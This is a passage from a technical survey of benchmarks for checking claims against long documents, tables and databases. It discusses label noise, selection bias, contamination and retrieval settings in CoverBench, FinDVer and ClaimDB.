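These steps produced about 7,000 candidates. The final test has 733.

### Choosing hard claims without collecting wrong labels

Cutting 7,000 claims down to the hard ones by selecting those that models get wrong would also keep mislabelled claims. Every dataset contains some wrong labels, and a correct verdict on a mislabelled claim counts as an error.

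How bad this gets depends on how good the model is. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, that the model gives the right verdict on a share *a* of the claims, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. Of the claims that count as model errors, the share with wrong labels is

$$\frac{ae}{ae + (1-a)(1-e)}$$

If 5% of labels are wrong and a model is right 60% of the time, 7% of the claims where it disagrees with the label are mislabeled. If the model is right 95% of the time, half of those claims are mislabeled.

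Audits of other datasets have found this pattern. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, released in August 2026, is a corrected version of a test on long documents. Its reviewers looked for annotation errors among questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, because, according to the paper, such errors concentrate there. *AtomCite* (2026), which describes a system for checking page citations, reports that labels were wrong 72.9% of the time when the main system disputed them, but only 2.3% of the time when only the comparison systems did.

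Jacovi and colleagues used two rules that avoid the problem. The first was to keep claims that two models misjudged *without seeing the evidence*. In this claim-only setting, a model has to guess unless the wording reveals the label or the model has memorised the item. A guess is right half the time, so *a* = 0.5 and the formula above reduces to *e*, meaning that the selected claims have the same share of wrong labels as the original set. The rule also tends to remove claims that the models can label from wording or memory.

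The rule is wasteful, since two models that guess independently will both be wrong on only a quarter of the claims. That matters little with 7,000 candidates, but it could make the method unusable for a small set of expert-written claims.

The second rule was to keep claims on which the two models disagreed. For both rules, Jacovi and colleagues used Mixtral and Starling-7B, which had similar overall performance. With only two labels, one of the models must be right when they disagree, so these claims help to tell models apart. The rule also doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels can't affect which claims are kept.

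This approach still selects claims by model error, because it collects wrong answers. If the reference answer is wrong and GPT-4o's answer is right, the correct answer enters the test labeled false. This should happen more often with GPT-4o than with the two weaker models, whose departures from the reference answer are mostly real mistakes. An auditor with limited time should start with the claims GPT-4o supplied.

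### What CoverBench contains and how models scored in 2024

The average CoverBench item has 3,500 tokens of evidence, and about 55% of the claims are true. The average overstates the typical length because HybridQA provides 5.9% of the items but about a third of all the tokens. Without it, the average would be about 2,500. More than half of the items come from sources that average under 1,300 tokens. The 28% from ContractNLI and PubMedQA test reasoning over text without tables. CoverBench tests a variety of difficult claims, but it is a poor guide to how a model would handle a 40,000-token filing.

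Jacovi and colleagues scored models by macro-F1, which gives the two labels equal weight, so that random guessing earns about 50. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68.9 and GPT-4o 66.5, and several smaller models did no better than guessing. These results are now history, but a second comparison is still useful, because it shows what the selection did. It sets scores on the final test beside scores on a random sample of the same size:

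| Model | Role in building the test | Random sample | Final test | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 68.8 | 62.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | None | 62.0 | 57.0 | 5.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | None | 61.1 | 54.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 57.8 | 54.5 | 3.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Supplied errors and selected items | 59.6 | 49.0 | 10.6 |
| Starling-7B | Selected items | 58.2 | 52.1 | 6.1 |
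| Gemma-1.1-7B | Supplied errors | 48.5 | 46.1 | 2.4 |

With samples of this size, a difference of up to about five points could be due to chance, so some of the individual drops mean little. But all seven models scored lower on the final test, as expected if the selection worked. Part of the drop probably comes from removing claims that models could label without the evidence. Those claims inflate scores without measuring verification, so removing them improves the test even if the remaining claims are no harder to reason about.

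### Bias against the models that supplied the errors

Mixtral's score fell more than any other model's between the random sample and the final test. It scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on the random sample but 5.5 points lower on the final test. Mixtral had supplied almost half of the collected wrong answers and had helped choose the items, so the final test contains many claims it was likely to get wrong. Jacovi and colleagues mark as unreliable the scores of all four models that helped build the test.

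This also applies to the top of the 2024 ranking. GPT-4o supplied some of the false claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied none, so Claude's 2.4-point lead is not good evidence that it was the better verifier.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering a test with one model can also make it unfairly hard for others built on the same pretrained model. On two of the filtered tests, all the models scored within about ten points of each other, so a few items could change the ranking.

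Unrelated models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agreement is probably lower when models have to calculate a number, because there are many more possible wrong answers.

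Shared errors partly help this method, because a mistake collected from one model is likely to be a fair challenge for others. Splitting the false claims by the model that supplied them reveals bias. If a model does much worse on the claims it supplied than on the rest, and other models show no such difference, its overall score is too low. The simplest remedy is to leave a model's own errors out of its score, or to collect errors only from models that nobody plans to rank.

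### Wording that gives the label away

When Jacovi and colleagues converted PubMedQA's yes-or-no questions into statements, they noticed that claims containing a negation tended to be false, so a model could score well by looking for "not". This could happen if most of the original answers are yes, because the true claims would mostly take the form "the treatment improves survival", and reversing the answers would produce false claims of the form "the treatment does not improve survival".

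A claim's wording can give away its label in less obvious ways than a negation. GPT-5 had access to the names of the database's tables and columns when it wrote ClaimDB's unanswerable claims, and the judging models flagged 11% of those claims for leaking such details.

A claim-only score above chance is the sign of a giveaway, but memorised items would also raise that score, so it helps to run a second check with a program too simple to have memorised anything. In *GLEAN*, Wang (2026) trained a basic classifier on surface features of TabFact items, such as table size, the words and numbers shared by claim and table, and the presence of words like "not" and "highest". It was right 51.7% of the time, so TabFact's rules against obvious negation still seem to work. If a classifier like this scores at chance while a language model scores well above it, the more likely explanation is that the language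 model has memorised items, although it may also be recognising that some false claims are implausible.

Jacovi and colleagues say that claim-only selection neutralised the problem in PubMedQA, but the same step can overcorrect. Suppose 80 of 100 claims containing "not" are false, and a model calls all 100 false. Keeping only the claims it gets wrong leaves the 20 true ones, so "not" now perfectly predicts a true claim. A claim-only score far below chance is therefore also a warning. The check needs a model that was not used in the selection, because those that were will score badly by design.

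### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Jacovi and colleagues inspected ten random items from each dataset and dropped SciTab because too many of its labels were wrong. They don't say what the errors were. One possible cause is vague wording, since a third of the refuted claims that Lu and colleagues examined depended on a word of approximation, and the evidence seldom shows exactly when such a word stops being accurate. Lu and colleagues' annotators, whose kappa was 0.63, also agreed less than TabFact's when checking false claims, though the two studies used different versions of kappa.

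The datasets that stayed in CoverBench each had at most one wrong label among the ten items inspected. This is weak evidence of quality, because a dataset with 15% wrong labels would pass the same inspection more than half the time.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) later ran a more thorough check in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They collected 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including 265 from CoverBench, and ran four strong models on them. Where a model disagreed with the label, three further model judges examined its reasoning. Human annotators then checked the 344 claims for which all three judges approved the reasoning. Of these, 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous, and only 68 were real model errors.

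When a strong model disagrees with a label and gives reasons that hold up, the disagreement is a useful sign of label noise. In this sample, about four out of five such disagreements pointed to a problem with the claim or its label. The corrections also moved MiniCheck, a small model trained for verification, from second place to fifth among nine models.

In the CoverBench sample, 27 claims were ambiguous, the number of true claims rose from 134 to 139, and the number of false claims fell from 131 to 99. So at least 32 of the 131 false claims, about a quarter, were either ambiguous or supported by the evidence. For some of these, a model's answer may have been right and the reference answer wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of false claims fell by a fifth across all 14 benchmarks, most of which did not get their claims this way.

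The annotators judged the models' reasoning, which may have swayed them toward the models' verdicts. The method also cannot detect a wrong label that all four models agreed with. Seo and colleagues also found duplicate items in CoverBench, so the test is slightly smaller than it looks.

A test built from disagreements may include more ambiguous claims, because two competent models can disagree when a claim has two reasonable readings. The effect seems small in CoverBench, where about 10% of claims were ambiguous, compared with 9% in the other benchmarks.

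Seo and colleagues attribute about 10% of the ambiguous cases to numerical precision, such as a claim of 1000 when the document gives 1000.3. A rounding rule in the instructions to both annotators and models would settle most of these. The largest group, at 38%, came from documents that were incomplete or contained only hints of the relevant fact, and these cases are harder to fix without a third label.

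### Memorised test items

*Contamination* means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. A contaminated model can give the right verdict from memory, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a new document.

The easiest check for memorised answers is to have a model label the claims without the evidence. GPT-5-mini, the best model on ClaimDB, was right 36.7% of the time without access to the database, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels. This is good evidence that it hadn't memorised answers it could recall from the claim alone, but it might still recognise an item when it saw the claim and the evidence together.

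To test for that, researchers can change the item. Wang's checks include rewording the text, renaming columns and shuffling rows or columns. A verifier that reads the table should give the same verdict after a harmless change, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that it relied on the original form, though it might also just be bad at reading shuffled tables. Wang had people judge whether the right answer had stayed the same in 1,000 altered items. Rewording and renaming mostly preserved it, but replacing a value with another from the same column rarely did. Swapping a value is a stronger test because a model that relies on memory will repeat the old verdict, but someone has to work out the new label first.

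Preventing contamination is harder, and the protection weakens over time. Zhao and colleagues used filings from January to April 2024, which were too recent for most models' training data at the time, and kept the labels of their main test set private. Those filings are now well over two years old, so current models may have trained on them, though the labels should still be safe if they have stayed private. Jacovi and colleagues hoped that new false claims, reworded questions and reformatted tables would make old items harder to recognise. They say they cannot guarantee against contamination and ask model developers to check their training data for CoverBench. CoverBench and its labels have been public since 2024, so anyone who reports a new score on it should also run a claim-only test.

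### Synthetic claims about long documents

This checking takes longer when each claim comes with a long document. Tests on long documents would take much less time to build if a model could write good claims and label them correctly. Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) studied this approach in *SynClaimEval*, mainly as a way to train verifiers. They had GPT-4o summarise government reports, meeting transcripts, medical papers and stories in up to 1,000 words, then write true claims from the summaries. GPT-4o also made two kinds of false variant. *Unverifiable* variants add a plausible detail that the document doesn't support, while *contradictory* ones negate the claim, change who did what, or distort its logic, for instance by swapping cause and effect.

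Three annotators checked 540 of the claims and agreed with 97–99% of the labels, but they only saw claims about documents cut to about 4,000 tokens. When GPT-4o graded claims about documents of up to 16,000 tokens, it accepted 98–100% of the negated claims as correctly made but only 72–84% of those with distorted logic. Some of the rejections may be GPT-4o's mistakes, but the human check cannot show whether they are because it did not cover the longer documents.

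The synthetic claims were also much easier than FinDVer's expert-written ones. These are F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, before any extra training:

| Model | Synthetic claims | FinDVer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o might have an advantage on claims it wrote, but the other three models show a similar gap. Document length must explain some of the gap, since FinDVer's filings are about eight times as long on average, and they also require calculations from tables. The summaries probably contribute too, because a claim written from a summary concerns something important enough to be included, while the note that changes the verdict in the sales example would be among the first details left out.

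Training on the synthetic claims had mixed results. Llama's score on FinDVer rose from 0.55 to 0.63 with a mixture of synthetic claims, and to 0.65 when Elaraby and Maheswari added ANLI, a set of short human-written examples. ANLI alone raised it to 0.61, so most of the gain didn't require long documents. Qwen's score fell from 0.66 to between 0.60 and 0.62 with every kind of synthetic claim they tried. Training on longer versions of the documents generally helped more than training on shorter ones, and a mix of contradictory and unverifiable claims usually worked better than unverifiable claims alone.

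The models' explanations improved more consistently than their verdicts, judging by GPT-4o's pairwise comparisons of the explanations. But GPT-4o was asked which explanation was "more detailed and supportive", and that wording favours longer ones.

The 0.97 is the most important number here for anyone building a test, because a set of claims on which a 2024 model is almost perfect can't be used to rank the models of late 2026, however clean its labels are. Synthetic claims could still help screen out weak verifiers, or experts could use them as first drafts and make them harder by moving the deciding fact into a footnote or a second table.

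## Giving the model a long document: whole, in retrieved parts, or only the evidence

When the evidence is a whole annual report, testers must decide how much of it the model sees, and there are three common choices. In the *long-context setting*, the model sees the entire document. In the *retrieval setting*, which papers often call RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), the model sees only a few passages and tables picked by a search program. With *oracle evidence*, the model sees exactly the passages and tables that annotators marked as needed.

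The choice affects what a wrong verdict means. Suppose a verifier accepts the false claim that comparable sales rose by more than 5%. The sales table gives a rise of 6.2%, but a note shows that a unit is missing from the 2023 figure. With oracle evidence, the verifier received the table, the note and little else, so it must have reasoned badly. With the whole report, it may have overlooked the note. With retrieval, it may never have received the note, because a search based on the claim would easily find the table but the note may share hardly any words with the claim. The verifier would then calculate the rise correctly from the table and be marked wrong because the search missed the note.

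Running the same model in all three settings helps to separate errors in reasoning from errors in finding the evidence. Errors that remain with oracle evidence come from reasoning or from mistakes in the answer key. Compared with that setting, the extra errors with the whole document come from having to find the evidence among everything else, and the extra errors with retrieval come from the search.

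### The filings and claims in FinDVer

In FinDVer, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in all three settings on the same 700 claims. The documents are 523 quarterly and annual reports that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between January and April 2024. They average about 40,000 tokens and 42 tables.

The researchers sampled passages at random to spread the evidence through the documents, and had annotators write true claims about those passages. The annotators also altered true claims to make false ones, and marked the paragraphs and tables that each verdict depends on.

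The claims are of three kinds. *Information extraction* claims require facts from about three places in the filing. *Numerical reasoning* claims are shorter and require a calculation, usually with figures from two places. *Knowledge-intensive* claims require facts from nearly four places, plus accounting or regulatory knowledge that the filing doesn't contain.

Zhao and colleagues call their annotators financial experts, but only three of the seven had held jobs in finance, and the other four had only done internships. Still, the labels were checked carefully. A second annotator labelled each claim independently and wrote out the reasoning, first listing the relevant facts and then working through them step by step. The two labels matched 90.3% of the time, and a third annotator reviewed the claims where they differed.

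One published example is the claim that a company's net interest expense in 2023 was $183,479,000. That figure is in the filing, but it is the interest on the company's debt before subtracting $2,483,000 of capitalised interest. The net expense was $180,996,000, so the evidence refutes the claim. A verifier that only looked for the number would find it in the right table and accept the claim.

### Three versions of one benchmark

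Zhao and colleagues give FinDVer's size as 4,000 claims in the abstract on the conference website, 2,100 in the proceedings paper and 2,400 in the preprint.

| | Website abstract | Proceedings paper | Preprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 4,000 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Kinds of claim | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claims with public labels | not given | 600 | 700 |
| Models tested | 25 | 19 | 16 |
| Average tables per filing | not given | 79 | 42 |
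| Best model | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77.2%) | GPT-4o (76.2%) |
| Setting of that score | not given | Whole filing | Ten retrieved items |

The preprint is probably the newest version, since it includes models from as late as October 2024. The abstract seems to date from an earlier plan. A caption in the proceedings paper still lists "comparative analyses" as a fourth type of reasoning, although the paper has only three sets of claims.

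The difference matters most for the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the proceedings paper but sixth on the preprint's private test set, with 70.4%. The proceedings paper also gives inconsistent scores for GPT-4o. Its main results give 75.7% with the whole filing and 73.7% with retrieval, but its comparison of prompts gives 77.2% and 75.0%, which are Claude's scores, so that row is probably mislabeled. The length of the filings is also uncertain, because the proceedings paper gives a similar figure, 41,000, as a word count. If that is right, the filings are longer than 40,000 tokens, probably by a third or more.

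At least one later study seems to have mixed the preprint and proceedings versions of FinDVer. In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) trained a small verifier on synthetic financial claims and report that it got 75.6% of FinDVer's extraction claims right, ahead of the much larger Mixtral-8x22B at 70.0%. A score of 75.6% is exactly 189 of the preprint's 250 extraction claims, but it doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 200 in the proceedings paper. The other models' scores, however, match the proceedings paper almost exactly. The verifier was therefore probably tested on different claims from the other models, so its lead of a few points means little.

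### Where GPT-4o's errors came from

Only the preprint includes oracle evidence. These are GPT-4o's scores on its 700 public claims, with the model writing out its reasoning before each verdict:

| What GPT-4o saw | Accuracy | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten retrieved passages or tables | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| The whole filing | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| Oracle evidence | 83.0% | 17.0% |

GPT-4o made almost as many errors when given exactly the right evidence as when given the whole filing, so most of its errors with the whole filing did not come from failing to find the evidence. Retrieval raised its error rate by about seven points, but about two-thirds of its errors under retrieval (17.0 of 24.7 points) would presumably have occurred even with a perfect search.

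These are net figures. The results for the whole filing and the oracle evidence differ by about four claims out of 700, but the model could have judged dozens of claims correctly in one setting and wrongly in the other. Comparing the verdicts on individual claims would show how many changed.

Accuracy with oracle evidence is also not a strict upper limit, because annotators can leave something out. When two reviewers rated a sample of 100 claims, 15 scored below 4 out of 5 for the completeness of their evidence. A model with the whole filing might find what was missing in such cases. Six of the 100 labels also scored below 4 for correctness. If all six are wrong, incorrect labels could explain up to a third of GPT-4o's errors with oracle evidence.

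It is also uncertain how much better models do with the whole document than with retrieved parts. GPT-4o scored 7.1 points higher with the whole filing in the preprint, but only 2.0 points higher in the proceedings paper.

### Weaker models and written reasoning

For weaker models, the whole filing could be much worse than a few retrieved items. The preprint gives scores with and without written reasoning (chain of thought):

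| Model | Whole filing, verdict only | Whole filing, with reasoning | Ten items, verdict only | Ten items, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 82.4% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1% | 69.0% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 66.9% | 61.6% | 66.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 49.6% | 52.7% | 59.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.7% | 53.6% | 62.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.1% | 54.1% | 50.6% | 58.4% |

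All five small models did no better than guessing when they had to give a verdict on a whole filing without writing out their reasoning first. With written reasoning, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gained 17.9 and 15.2 points. The gains were smaller with ten retrieved items, which suggests that reasoning helped these models find the evidence as well as assess it. A model that first copies out the relevant figures has them in the text just before its verdict.

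Ministral-8B and Qwen2-7B stayed close to chance on whole filings even with written reasoning, although both scored above 67% on ten retrieved items. All of these models accept inputs of 128,000 tokens, so the filings fitted. GPT-4o, by contrast, did better on the whole filing without written reasoning than on ten retrieved items with it.

Zhao and colleagues made two choices that probably held scores down. They limited replies to 512 tokens, which is very few for a multi-step calculation and would cut off many current models before they reached a verdict. They also assigned a random label to any reply without a readable verdict, which pulls weak models' scores toward 50%.

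### How much the search has to find

To retrieve evidence, a program splits the document into pieces, scores each piece against the claim and keeps the few that score highest. Zhao and colleagues treated each paragraph or table as a piece and gave the model the top 3, 5 or 10 in their original order. They measured *recall*, the share of the marked evidence that the search found.

They compared three search methods. BM25 is a keyword method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight. Contriever, an older open model, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

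| Search method | Items | Recall | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 3 | 11.6% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Contriever | 10 | 28.2% | 65.6% | 70.1% |
| BM25 | 3 | 32.0% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 3 | 34.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| BM25 | 10 | 46.4% | 73.9% | 78.1% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 10 | 51.7% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| Oracle evidence | – | – | 83.0% | 83.6% |

Accuracy generally rises with recall, but it is higher than recall alone would predict. Suppose that a share *r* of claims arrive with all their evidence, that the model is right on a share *a* of those, and that it guesses on the rest. Its accuracy would be

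$$r a + \frac{1 - r}{2}$$

With *r* = 0.517 and *a* = 0.83, the predicted accuracy is 67%, but GPT-4o scored 75.3%. Filings often state the same figure in several places, so the search may have found a copy that wasn't marked as evidence. Part of the evidence can also be enough to refute a claim. Worse, the wording of some claims may give away the label, which could be checked by giving the model only the claims.

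Contriever's ten items had lower recall than the OpenAI method's three, yet all four large models that Zhao and colleagues tested scored higher with Contriever's ten. The additional items were evidently useful even when annotators hadn't marked them as evidence. Recall of marked evidence is therefore a good way to spot a poor search method, but it is only a rough guide for choosing between two decent ones.

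Missing evidence may also affect true and false claims differently. A true claim looks unsupported when its evidence is missing, and a test with two labels has no option for "not enough evidence". The precision and recall that Sharma and colleagues report imply that their verifier rejected 52 of 125 true claims but accepted only 9 of 125 false ones. It was trained to answer "no" whenever a document didn't support a claim, so gaps in the retrieved evidence may explain many of those rejections.

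### Keyword search or embeddings

BM25 had lower recall than OpenAI's embeddings at every setting, but models scored higher with it in 10 of 12 comparisons. Its average lead was 1.8 points with three or five retrieved items and disappeared with ten. All 12 comparisons use the same claims, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be. Still, they show that BM25, an old method that needs little compute, can compete with embeddings on this task.

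Embeddings can do much better than BM25 on questions. In *FinDER* (2025), a test of search on financial questions, BM25 found 11.7% of the relevant context and the best embedding model found 26.0%. The difference from FinDVer may arise because its annotators wrote each claim with the passage in front of them and probably reused its wording, whereas someone asking a question may not know what words the filing uses. If so, BM25 would do worse on claims from a journalist or another model than it did on FinDVer.

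Neither method is reliable on financial documents. The best embedding model in FinDER found only 22.6% of the context for questions about footnotes and 15.8% for questions about financials. *VERAFI* (2025) reports 66.7% recall for the best of six methods, which selected results with embeddings and then reordered them with a second model.

Some newer systems combine the two approaches. *VeriFin* (2026) first works out which line items a query needs, such as revenue or net income, and searches for each of them separately. It scores a piece of the filing *c* against an expanded query *q* as

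$$S(q, c) = \cos\big(e(q), e(c)\big) + \lambda \, S_{\text{lex}}(q, c)$$

The first term measures how similar the two embeddings are. The second, weighted by λ, rewards exact matches with table row labels. This should help find the right row, but it might miss a note that changes what the row means. A simple precaution is to keep each table and its notes together as one piece.

The usual reason to retrieve parts of a document is cost. One run of 700 claims on whole filings takes about 28 million input tokens. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, splits sources into pieces of about 1,000 tokens and gives its checker only the top few, both to save money and because irrelevant text can mislead the checker. The FinDVer results support the concern about irrelevant text for small models but not for GPT-4o. If people will use a verifier with a retrieval step, the test should include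 that step, and a run with oracle evidence on a sample of the claims will show how much accuracy is lost in retrieval.

### Four kinds of error and a human baseline

Zhao and colleagues read 75 claims that GPT-4o got wrong, 25 of each kind, and sorted the errors into four types. The sales example shows what each would look like:

- *Extraction error*: the model misses the note, or reads the wrong cell in the right table.
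- *Numerical reasoning error*: it divides the increase by the 2024 figure instead of the 2023 figure.
- *Domain knowledge deficiency*: it doesn't know what "comparable" means in company reporting.
- *Computation error*: it sets up the right division and gets the wrong answer.

The paper doesn't report how many errors were of each type, so a developer can't use it to decide what to fix first. The proceedings paper lists the same four types for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given the whole filing. GPT-4o was weakest on numerical claims. With retrieval, it scored 71.3% on these in the private test set, compared with 76.8% on knowledge-intensive claims and 80.7% on extraction.

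For comparison, two finance professionals with the CFA qualification scored 93.3% and two computer science undergraduates scored 86.7%. They checked only 60 claims, 20 of each kind, so the gap between professionals and students is four claims. The 95% confidence interval for the professionals is roughly 84% to 97%, and it should be wider because the claims came in groups of four from the same documents.

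Zhao and colleagues compare the professionals' 93.3% with GPT-4o's 76.2% on the private test set. But GPT-4o was given only ten retrieved items for that score, while the professionals presumably had the whole filing. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o's 82.4%, which reduces the gap from 17 points to 11. GPT-4o probably trailed the professionals in 2024. The evidence that it trailed the undergraduates is weak, since a gap of 4.3 points on so few claims could easily be due to chance.

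### Where the evidence sits in a long input

Where the evidence appears in a long input can also affect the verdict. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested this with claims from FEVEROUS and two other datasets. They inserted the evidence into unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, at 11 positions from start to finish, in inputs of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

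Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end, but the effect varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B judged 62% of the FEVEROUS claims correctly with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. When the evidence was halfway through 16,000 tokens, it scored 52%, worse than with no evidence. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 64% in its worst arrangement, while Qwen3-32B never fell below 70% on these claims.

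Text about llamas is easy to ignore, but the other tables in a filing may be more distracting because they contain the same row names and years as the right one. However, the models tested are small or old, and a frontier model may do much better.

Researchers disagree about whether models retrieve information more reliably from the start or the end of the input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models usually recall the most recent text best. *LongCrafter* (2026) found the reverse in some small models, whose retrieval got worse as the right document moved later in a list of 20. Accuracy fell to about 40% for one version of Qwen2.5-7B. Training on a different set of examples made accuracy nearly perfect at every position, so the weakness is at least partly due to training.

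An evaluator can check for this without new runs by sorting the verdicts according to where the marked evidence appears in the document. FinDVer's annotations include those positions.

### Table format and table length

The text format of a table usually changes accuracy by only a few points, though recent results include some exceptions. In *LTEM*, accuracy on one set of questions was 77.7% with tables in LaTeX, a typesetting language, compared with 81.2% for HTML and 80.8% for comma-separated values. Accuracy can be lower with pictures of tables than with text. In *TeleTables*, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.2% with images and 85.6% with HTML.

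A table's format can matter a lot when a model has to count rows and columns. *NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to find single cells in 750 tables. Some questions gave the cell's position, such as the third row and fourth column, and others described it by its headings. On tables with multi-level headers, DeepSeek-R1 found 72.4% of cells by position in Markdown but only 9.6% in HTML, probably because merged cells make it unclear which column is the fourth. When the questions used headings, the format made almost no difference (85.6% and 84.8%).

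GPT-4o found 68% of cells when given their headings but only 26% when given their positions. Wang and colleagues take the poor results on positions as a sign that models may owe their scores on harder table tests to shortcuts. That conclusion seems too strong for claim verification, where the 68% figure is the better guide because claims nearly always name a row and rarely number it.

How well software extracts a table may matter more than the table's format. The documents in *OfficeQA Pro* are US Treasury bulletins, many of them scans. Agents' scores improved by an average of 16.1% in relative terms when they were given structured text produced by a specialised parser. FinDVer avoids most of this problem because its filings were already in HTML.

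Larger tables are harder for models, even when the task is a simple look-up by position. Wang and colleagues cut tables to sizes from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 cells and found that accuracy fell as table size increased. Models, including GPT-4o, did better on the first and last rows than on those in between, so they can miss evidence in the middle of a table, as they can in a document.

It is better to report table size in tokens than in rows, because row counts can understate a table's length. In *RUST-BENCH* (2025), a set of questions about science and sports tables, the average table has only 45 rows but takes about 23,000 tokens because many cells contain text. That is more than half the length of a FinDVer filing.

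An evaluator can test whether a result depends on format by presenting the same tables in several ways. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025) uses seven formats and four layout changes, such as shuffling the rows or swapping rows and columns.

### Training on table data

Training on tables can improve how models handle long inputs in general. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*, offer a mathematical explanation based on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one token tells you about another. In ordinary text, it fades as the distance *d* between the tokens grows. In a table with *m* columns, written out row by row, it returns to the same level at every multiple of *m*:

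$$I_{\text{text}}(d) \sim C\,d^{-0.5} \qquad\qquad I_{\text{table}}(km) = I^{\text{same}} > 0$$

Here *k* is the number of rows between two cells, and each cell counts as one token. In a table with five columns, if a cell contains a year, the cell 500 places later probably does too. The theorem is less surprising than it looks, because it assumes that each column has its own typical values throughout. But it does give a reason to expect that models will learn from questions about tables to connect distant parts of their input.

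Xie and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions about tables of up to 16,000 tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven long-context tests rose from 40.1% to 48.4%, and the benefit extended to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Their results suggest that the structure of tables is not the main reason for the gain, although they say it is. Training on tables with meaningless contents and simple instructions produced a gain of only 1.7 points, about a fifth of the total.

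None of those seven tests involves judging claims, and the evidence on verification is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained two models on 12,000 examples of finding cells, and both improved on average across four table benchmarks. On TabFact, the only one of the four that tests claim verification, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 62.8% to 78.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.0% to 61.3%.

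## Checking claims against data too large to read

A company's filing fits easily into a million-token context window, but the average claim in *ClaimDB* comes with a database of about 110 million tokens. Methods for long documents don't work at this scale because the model can't read the whole database, and the ten passages a search might return aren't enough to calculate the average of four million rows. The verifier has to write and run a program that does the calculation, then judge the claim from the result.

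The usual language for this is SQL. A short piece of SQL, called a *query*, specifies which tables to combine, which rows to keep and what to calculate. The database software does the counting and adding, which prevents most arithmetic errors. The verifier still has to find out what the tables contain, work out which calculation corresponds to the claim, and notice when a result is misleading. The score therefore measures planning and querying as well as reading, and a model trained on little SQL may do badly for that reason alone.

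### Building claims from query answers

ClaimDB, from the University of Washington, builds on BIRD, a 2023 collection of questions about real databases. About 11,000 of BIRD's questions are public, each paired with a query that people wrote to answer it. The 80 databases cover subjects from ice hockey to toxicology.

The researchers kept a question only if its query sorted rows, calculated a value over many rows (such as a sum or an average), or joined at least three tables. They also dropped questions whose answers had more than ten rows, which left about 6,500 questions. They ran each query and gave the question and its answer to GPT-5, which wrote one to three claims that the answer supports, one to three that it contradicts, and up to five that can't be proved or disproved from the database.

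After quality checks, the benchmark has 53,368 claims. The evidence supports 12,855 of them and contradicts 16,529, and the other 23,984 are unanswerable. The average claim comes with 11.3 tables and 4.6 million records.

Those averages are per claim, so they give more weight to the larger databases, which supplied more of the claims. The researchers say reading the data is practically impossible for more than half of the 80 databases, so it may be possible for the rest. Some claims also depend on very few rows. For example, the selection rules keep a query for films with the keyword "extremis" because it joins three tables, though the answer may be a single title.

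### One claim from question to verdict

One of BIRD's questions is which California cities have the lowest enrolment in grades 1 through 12. The answer is Coulterville, Pinecrest, Shaver Lake, Emigrant Gap and Hyampom. From this, GPT-5 wrote the claim that these five cities have the state's lowest enrolment in kindergarten through grade 12.

A verifier that receives this claim would first list the tables and columns. It would find enrolment figures for each school in a table called `frpm` and the school's city in a table called `schools`, with a shared code to link them. It could then run a query like this:

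```
SELECT schools.City, SUM(frpm."Enrollment (K-12)") AS pupils
FROM frpm JOIN schools ON frpm.CDSCode = schools.CDSCode
GROUP BY schools.City
ORDER BY pupils
LIMIT 5;
```

This matches each school to its city, adds up the pupils in each city, sorts the cities from fewest pupils to most and returns the first five. If these are the five cities in the claim, the verdict is *entailed*.

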